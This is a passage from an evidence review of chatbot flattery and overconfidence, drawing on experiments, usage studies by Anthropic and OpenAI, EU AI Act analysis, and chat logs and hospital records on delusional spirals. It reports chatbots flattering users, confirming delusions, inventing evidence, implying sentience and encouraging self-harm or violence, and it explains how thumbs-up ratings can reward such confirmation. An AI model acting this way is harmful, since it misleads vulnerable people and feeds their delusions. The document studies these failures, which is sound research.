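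The smaller effects in real conflicts are consistent with people being harder to sway when the matter is their own, but the experiments differed in many other ways and did not randomly assign people to real or imagined conflicts. Cheng and colleagues (2025) also chose relatively low-stakes real conflicts to avoid distressing participants, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper. The experiments therefore show that flattery can shift people's judgement when little is at stake, which counts against calling it harmless in casual use, but they do not show its effect in high-stakes conflicts such as custody disputes.

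In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. Users who are sincerely sceptical of a chatbot's answers may therefore still be swayed by them. An approving reply in neutral, machine-like language also changed people's judgement as much as a warm one, which again suggests that endorsement matters more than tone.

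The experiments had no neutral group. The disapproving chatbot may have made participants more apologetic than they would have been alone, so flattery may explain only part of the difference between the groups. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers tended to take it as approval. They also measured mainly what people said they would do, and people who rate themselves as willing to apologise on a seven-point scale may not go on to apologise.

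A later experiment tested a decision involving money and found no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

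The average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though participants thought the flattering AI was a much better adviser and scored it 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.35 for the humans.

This is the best evidence here that a chatbot can influence what people say more than what they do, but it is not strong evidence that it has no influence on what they do. Donations were £4.60 lower after AI advice than with no advice, and the study's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The researchers' analysis found only weak support for no difference between those two groups, and moderate support for no difference between AI and human advice.

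Flattery would also produce this result. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged one. An adviser who approves of every plan, generous or stingy, leaves the average donation unchanged. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model on its own, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a sum at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. That may be tactful, since the money belonged to the participant. But if a user's plan is bad, an adviser that adapts to it in this way does harm by leaving it unchanged.

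Human advisers rarely challenged anyone either (3% of conversations), so people lost little here by asking an AI. Maier and colleagues suspect that Cheng and colleagues exaggerated the difference between AI and people by comparing the models largely with Reddit users, who like to argue. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held with other human judges. Maier and colleagues also found the AI more flattering when people and AI gave advice under the same conditions.

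### What researchers can put at risk

A donation has no wrong answer, and most participants will never receive a lottery prize. The experiments that used real problems or bad advice have other gaps, largely because researchers have a duty not to hurt anyone.

| Experiment | What participants could lose | Whether they received bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Their own health, job or relationship could suffer | Almost never, because a filter removed it |
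| Marcoccia and colleagues | Up to 60 cents | Nearly always |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Some goodwill in a past, fairly mild conflict | Often, if the participant had been in the wrong |
| Bean and colleagues | Nothing | Sometimes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Nothing | One-sided examples, but no false ones |
| Maier and colleagues | Part of a possible £97 | No answer was wrong |

No experiment in the table combines bad advice with a serious loss. Luettgau and colleagues say it would be ethically very difficult even to assign people to problems of different severity, and no ethics board would let researchers give wrong doses to patients to see who noticed.

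Researchers could raise the stakes without endangering anyone. They could pay a month's wages for correct answers instead of ten cents, or give pharmacists and lawyers flawed advice about invented cases in a simulation that their employer will assess. They could also record whether participants open another source before answering, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not do. This would distinguish people who checked and were still fooled from people who never checked. A warning might help people who never check, but people who check with the same chatbot need a different source.

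## What people bring to chatbots and how often the failures appear

In real conversations, people ask chatbots about their own illnesses, debts and marriages, which the experiments had to leave out. They use the same chatbots for trivial questions, so the user often determines the stakes, not the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published counts drawn from such conversations.

### The advice people ask for

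Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In about 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked what they should do about something in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest covered law, parenting, personal development, ethics and spirituality.

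The stakes vary widely within these topics. One person asked whether their text messages sounded clingy, while others asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Anthropic found many such high-stakes questions, mostly about law, parenting, health and money, but its post does not give their share of the total.

The 6% figure also leaves out some serious uses, because Anthropic excluded requests for objective information. A person who asked whether two medicines interact might not count as seeking guidance, even if they were about to take both.

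Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional. For these users, a doctor or lawyer is less likely to catch an error. About 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, including from friends, family and websites. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot who else they have asked.

### Where Claude flattered people

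Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the guidance conversations for flattery. It assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It flagged flattery in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, and a quarter of them contained flattery, so they account for about 3 percentage points of the overall 9% rate. The other 88% of conversations averaged just under 7%, even with spirituality included. Flattery was not most common in medicine, law or finance, the usual examples of high-stakes subjects.

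This somewhat supports the benign view, since Claude seems to flatter less on several subjects where a mistake could be expensive or dangerous. But the gap isn't large enough to settle the matter. If the rate for health were about 7%, it would be a little over a quarter of the rate for relationships. Health conversations would still do more harm on average than relationship conversations if the typical loss from bad advice were four times as large, other things being equal.

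Also, the grader checked for flattery, not errors, so a calm, frank reply that gave the wrong dose would pass. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about overconfidence or fabrication in medical conversations.

The stakes of relationship questions vary widely. A user may ask about a partner's emoji or about whether to leave a violent home. In one common failure, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In another, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

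Anthropic offers two explanations for Claude's high rate of flattery in conversations about relationships. The first is that users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude flattered in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The second is that Claude heard only one side of each story.

More frequent pushback can explain very little of the gap. Suppose pushback raises flattery by 9 percentage points in any conversation. Six more conversations with pushback per hundred would then raise the flattery rate by only about half a point, but the rate for relationship conversations was 16 points above average. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in those conversations, most of the gap must have another cause. A plausible one is that the model hears only one side of the story. It can't check a user's account of what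 their husband said, whereas it can check a claim about a drug against what it learned in training.

Anthropic then tried to reduce flattery in its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It created artificial conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave many one-sided details. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user, as though the earlier replies were their own.

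Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation about whether texts were clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 maintained that the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

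Anthropic chose relationships because that topic produced the most flattering conversations. Ranking topics by expected harm might have put medication doses or immigration first. The company says it plans to build separate tests for high-stakes subjects, especially for people who have nobody else to ask, and cites the UK advice trial as a reason.

### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for risks more serious than ordinary flattery, namely that a conversation might lead people to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

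The first of these risks, called reality distortion, is the closest to flattery and overconfidence. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, a user with generic symptoms fears a rare disease, and Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats. Severe cases occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Mild cases, such as Claude failing to correct a mistaken statistic, occurred in about 1 in 60.

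Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that flattery was the most common mechanism behind the moderate and severe cases. The second was false precision, where Claude gave exact answers about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was less common. Typically, a user asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user made a further claim based on it. Most of these conversations got worse as they went on.

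The rates varied widely by subject. The paper reports moderate or severe risk, counting all three types, in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 3% for legal and government conversations and about 1.2% for business and finance. The chart's figures are slightly higher than those in the paper's text, so small differences between subjects mean little.

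Health therefore looks worse here than in the guidance study, while finance still looks fairly good. But the two studies measured different things, so a user who hands every treatment decision to Claude could count towards the 5% even if Claude never flattered them.

All of these rates describe potential harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues compare it to the power a doctor has over a patient from controlling prescriptions and knowing more. Whether that power does harm depends on how the doctor uses it. Similarly, a user may dismiss Claude's confirmation of a rare disease and book an appointment anyway.

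The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some then ended relationships, filed documents or confronted the people they suspected. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it.

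The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who come to harm may never return to tell the chatbot. Some could also be too high, since nobody checked the users' accounts of what they had done. Anthropic describes the evidence as reasonable but not confirmed. It is also impossible to determine from the logs how many of these people would have believed the same thing without Claude.

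The ratings are rough. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rates moderate and the model rates severe counts as agreement. The 1 in 1,300 figure depends on the line between moderate and severe, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### What the thumbs-up button rewards

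Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same harm ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely to get a thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed for some users once they appeared to have acted. Those who had sent a message that didn't sound like them, or followed a moral verdict they came to doubt, gave fewer thumbs up than average. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated their conversations more favourably than average, and most gave no sign of regret, presumably because they still thought the belief was true.

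This matters if a company trains its chatbot on these ratings, because they can correct mistakes that users come to recognise but reinforce the ones that users never notice. If a woman regrets sending a cruel message to her sister and clicks thumbs down, training makes such messages a little less likely. If a man clicks thumbs up after the chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him, training makes that kind of confirmation more likely.

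In Christiano's terms, retraining on user feedback would not fix mistakes that deceive users, because the most deceived users would report success. The April 2025 GPT-4o update used this kind of feedback as a training signal.

Companies can use a more careful signal than raw ratings, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one: a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score replies to 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into bad behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common. The reward model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not reliably reduce them either.

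The ratings are weak evidence about what people want. Only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the chatbot's patience and put up with its agreement.

The same data suggest that potentially harmful conversations became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, and the mix of people who clicked the buttons may also have changed. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. Both trends could be real if people were bringing more personal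 and more serious problems to models that flattered them less.

### From a small rate to a large number

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

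As Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The first of the company's percentages then becomes

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 = 560{,}000$$

people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same sum gives 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These figures count users, not failures. They do not show that ChatGPT answered these people badly or made anyone ill, and OpenAI points out that any very large group will include some people in distress. Estimating the number of harmful replies would require knowing how often ChatGPT went wrong in such conversations. For ordinary use, OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%, but it did not give the rate before or after.

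OpenAI gave absolute scores for deliberately difficult tests. The updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of replies about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, up from 27% for the previous version, and in 91% of replies about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that these tests do not represent typical conversations, so multiplying 560,000 people by the 8% failure rate would give a meaningless number. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so small differences in scores are also hard to interpret.

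Rare events are hard to count, even before anyone judges the chatbot's replies. Suppose OpenAI's detector wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000. Among 800 million people, that would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week. If the published estimate of 560,000 included them all, only about 160,000 would be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. The detector must also miss some people, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

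The rate also depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. At a rate of 1 severe case in 1,300 Claude conversations, a person who had five conversations a week would have about an 18% chance of encountering at least one within a year, if the cases were spread evenly.

These conversations are almost certainly not spread evenly across users. Anthropic found that they mostly involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotional and personal decisions. Most users therefore face a risk much smaller than 18%, and a few face a much larger one. The chat logs of people who came to harm give an idea of what those few can go through.

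Sharma, McCain and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion daily.

### Whether developers can exclude the serious uses

If a few kinds of conversation carry most of the risk, the obvious response is to exclude them. A developer could declare that its chatbot is for drafting emails and planning holidays, and that asking it about a breast lump is misuse. Flattery and overconfidence would then be benign in every permitted use.

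A November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. But the law firm Baker Donelson advised its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would keep working as before and that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. The firm read the policy change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as protecting themselves by shifting responsibility to users.

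Microsoft's terms for its Copilot chatbot went further, describing it as "for entertainment purposes only" and telling people not to rely on it for important advice, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. Microsoft has since said that the wording needs updating. The company also offers Copilot Health. In *About Copilot Health*, it invites people to discuss their lab results and what their symptoms might mean, and to connect their health records if they wish. On the same page, Microsoft states that the product is not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions.

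Explaining a blood test is different from diagnosing an illness, and a patient who understands the test may have a better conversation with the doctor. But someone asking a chatbot what their chest pain might mean is unlikely to distinguish an explanation from a diagnosis. If the chatbot wrongly tells them that it is probably a pulled muscle, they may stay at home, even if a notice says the reply is not a diagnosis.

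Anthropic says that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance, yet health and wellness was the largest category of personal guidance that people asked it for. Many of these requests may have been about sleep or exercise, but some were about medication doses. Claude recommended human help in high-stakes conversations, which is useful to people who can get it. But some people came to Claude because they couldn't see a professional, and a rule that requires a professional's involvement doesn't help them.

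A developer could enforce its terms by making the chatbot refuse. This would prevent some bad advice, but the chatbot would need to recognise serious questions, and people do not always explain why they are asking. It would also refuse many harmless questions about sore knees and tenancy agreements. A person with no doctor or lawyer may then search the web or get no advice at all, and neither study measured whether those people would be better or worse off.

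Exclusions work better between companies than with members of the public, who click "accept" once and forget about it. A developer that sells its model to a hospital can put limits in a contract, and the hospital has a reason to follow them and staff who can.

### How the EU AI Act treats a chatbot with many uses

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans some uses, places strict requirements on those it classes as high-risk, requires openness about certain others and leaves the rest largely alone. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use appears on a list. Examples of listed uses in the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

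The classification depends heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. The law treats a use outside that purpose as misuse, even if it was foreseeable.

This works well for software that sorts CVs, because it has one job. General-purpose chatbots have many uses, and EU legislators added a separate chapter for the models behind them, including OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Computer security makes a similar split between a flaw's Base score and its Environmental score. But a chatbot that people use is also an AI system, so someone still has to decide what its purpose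 is.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a provider that presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses is treated as intending those uses, and the whole system counts as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and the same in every document.

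The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers. The reasoning resembles the worst-case rule in CVSS. It also implies that a developer can't make a chatbot low-stakes by adding a sentence to its terms.

The guidelines are not yet settled, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission has promised to adopt a final text by the end of 2026.

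An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the first set of requirements would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
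| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

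Even a strict reading of the draft would leave out much of the harm that flattery and overconfidence do. The Act's high-risk list covers specific uses, mostly by institutions that make decisions about people. A chatbot could become high-risk because its maker advertises it for recruitment, while most of the personal advice it gives is not on the list. The list does include triage of emergency patients, and Osborne Clarke, another law firm, thinks this could cover a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental-health crisis is and directs the response. It is less clear how the Act applies when a parent asks an ordinary chatbot whether a baby's fever can wait until morning.

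Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that changed a general chatbot's purpose by turning it into a triage tool could take on the legal duties of a provider. That makes sense for a hospital, which can test the tool and train its staff. The parent also changed the chatbot's purpose by asking the question, but has no way to test the answer.

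## Delusions reinforced by chatbots

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and a chatbot's affirmation strengthen each other over a long exchange. Eugene Torres, an accountant, for example, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Torres had no history of mental illness.

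Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a wider condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists often call cases like Torres's "AI psychosis", but this is not an established diagnosis.

### How a perfectly rational user can spiral

Like Batista and Griffiths, Chandra and colleagues studied how flattery could mislead someone who reasons without error. They simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, to which the true answer is yes. The user starts with a 50% belief in yes. In each of 100 rounds, she says yes or no with a probability that matches her belief in each answer. The bot receives two new pieces of evidence, like the day's headlines, and tells her about one of them. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

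Each headline has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it is invented. Otherwise it replies impartially, accurately reporting one headline chosen at random. This rule does not favour the false answer over the true one.

A spiral counts as catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer, which means odds of 99 to 1. Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other. She therefore crosses the line once the reports favouring the false answer outnumber those favouring the true one by 12, since $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. With an impartial bot, the chance of this ever happening is

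$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{12} \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. With a bot that always flatters, the rate is 50%. Its replies contain no information about the world, so the user becomes convinced of one answer or the other, depending largely on which opinion she happened to voice first.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Their settings imply a rate of at most about 3% at π = 0.1 and roughly 30% at π = 0.5. A bot that sometimes invented evidence at random also caused spirals, but at significantly lower rates, because random falsehoods do not follow the user's belief and so do not amplify it.

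They then tested two remedies. One stopped the bot from inventing anything, so it could flatter only by choosing which true headline to report. The other warned the user that the bot might be sycophantic. A warned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, and she estimates how sycophantic this one is while she learns about the question.

| Bot | User | Where flattery significantly raised the rate of catastrophic spirals |
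|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Unwarned | From π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| Reports only true evidence | Unwarned | From π = 0.1 upwards, but at lower rates |
| Can invent evidence | Warned | From π = 0.1 to 0.5, at much lower rates |
| Reports only true evidence | Warned | From π = 0.2 upwards, also at low rates |

Restricting the bot to true statements and warning users both helped, but neither eliminated the problem, even in combination. A truthful bot can still mislead by choosing which facts to present. When the user voices the false answer, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two headlines supports it, compared with 40% for a headline picked at random. Warnings worked best against the bots that flattered most, because constant agreement is easy to detect. Among warned users, the truthful bot did more damage than the bot that made things up,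 probably because selected facts look more like ordinary facts than invented ones do.

This matters for legal and medical products that search real documents before answering, because a system trained to win users' approval could still select documents that favor the user's view.

Warnings have had mixed results with real people. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

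### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation shows that flattery is enough to produce a spiral under certain assumptions, but it cannot show whether flattery has caused any real spiral, or how often. Chandra and colleagues say they chose the settings arbitrarily, though the values are plausible, and report that the overall pattern does not depend on them. They take 50–70% from *SycEval* as a rough estimate of π in real chatbots. Some of the medical tests described earlier found models giving in only about 7% of the time, and at that level the simulated rate of spirals would be small.

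The starting belief matters even more. Few people start out undecided about whether they are a prophet. Someone who begins with a 0.1% suspicion would need a lead of 29 misleading reports to become 99% sure, compared with 12 for someone undecided. She would also voice the suspicion only about once in a thousand rounds, so a flattering bot would nearly always confirm that she is not a prophet. The simulation explains how a serious doubt can grow into a conviction, but not how a bizarre idea first becomes plausible to someone. Lack of sleep, drugs or illness may be responsible for that.

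Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a chatbot's influence. This limit holds only for people who, like the simulated user, learn about the question from the chatbot alone. Someone who also talks to a sceptical sister could do better without being more rational. The simulated user would also change her mind if she saw enough contrary evidence, unlike a person with a clinical delusion.

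### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of real delusional spirals in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. They later drew on the same collection to build *DelusionEval*.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers then left out any logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 histories contain delusional thinking.

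There were too many messages to read and label by hand, so the team read samples, agreed on 28 behaviours to look for, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score every message for them. On 560 messages that people also labelled, Gemini's labels usually matched theirs, but agreement was poor for some behaviours and barely better than chance for chatbots claiming abilities they lack. Two researchers checked every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal flags and 51 of the 133 violent ones, which is a reason to treat the unchecked figures with caution.

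The paper's introduction reports signs of flattery in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The caption of its main chart says more than 70%, perhaps because the chart averages across participants instead of pooling their messages. Both figures cover a broad category that includes restating what the user has just said. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and a good counsellor does it too. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, which is more worrying. One told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

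About half the participants' logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One person tried to found a church. Another began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. One participant, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

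Chatbots often responded badly to people in crisis:

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he thought it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him. Chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases. One passage in the paper gives this rate as 17%, apparently through confusion with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. These rates come from a few dozen messages, some probably from the same few people, so they do not indicate how often chatbots encourage violence in general.

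The study has no comparison group. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, but had no logs from people who talked to GPT-4o for just as long and stayed well. If those logs contained as much flattery, flattery would be a normal feature of the product that harms only some users, and the 80% figure would not help identify those users. If healthy users' logs contained far less, flattery would look much more like a cause. Moore and colleagues say that their list of behaviours describes what happened to these participants and cannot be used to distinguish a delusional log from an ordinary one.

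In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both written such messages and stayed longer.

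### Hospital records

Hospital records avoid one weakness of the chat logs, because the patients didn't volunteer for a study about harmful chatbots. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far. It covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, for 215,712 people who had received mental-health care. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, 73 had notes that mentioned AI in a relevant way.

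The researchers divided these 73 into three groups. In 28, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The last 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

Of the patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and about 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. The difference could also arise because doctors meeting a patient with psychosis for the first time probably ask more about recent activities, and so hear more about chatbots.

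Few of the 28 patients seem to have been healthy before. Previously, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, AI had mainly become the subject of the delusion.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Some of that concentration is to be expected, because well over half of the study period fell after the release and many more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues do not claim that the model caused the cases.

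An earlier Danish study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, looked for a wider range of harm. A group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Chatbots had apparently helped some of these patients starve themselves or count calories, although the same obliging answers about calories are harmless to most people who ask.

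The same search found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness. The notes contained almost as many apparently good uses as bad ones. Neither total is reliable, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots and presumably recorded their use only when it seemed relevant.

For that reason, neither hospital study can establish a rate. The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of people in mental-health care there, and the 11 Danish patients with delusions were about 0.02%. Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% for ChatGPT messages. But their figure counts patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts messages, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

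### Reports from a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about people's lives but is much weaker evidence. It analyses 185 reports submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website. About half the people wrote about themselves and the rest about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The other 52 do not show that the chatbot challenged anyone, because many people may not have mentioned its replies.

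Of the 185 reports, 57% described social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described deaths by suicide. Grandiose delusions, such as believing oneself to be a great discoverer, were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones. Morrin and colleagues think flattery might explain this difference. A chatbot that praises every idea is well suited to encouraging grandiose beliefs, though it could also agree with persecutory ones.

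Among people who gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT a memory across chats. But only 86 reports included a date, and the reporting form opened in August 2025, when newspapers were covering such cases. People tend to report recent events, so the dates would probably cluster around the form's opening whatever OpenAI had done.

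The paper may also undercount mental illness. It records an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of reports, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, the figure was 55%.

The Human Line Project also supplied some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, and Chandra and colleagues cite its count of almost 300 cases. A reader who doesn't know this could easily count the same people more than once across the three papers.

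### Two patients who shared their transcripts

Doctors who write case reports can compare a patient's chats with the medical history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. After about 36 hours without enough sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

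At first the chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that nobody could download his full consciousness. She spent another sleepless night giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more certain that she could speak to him, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

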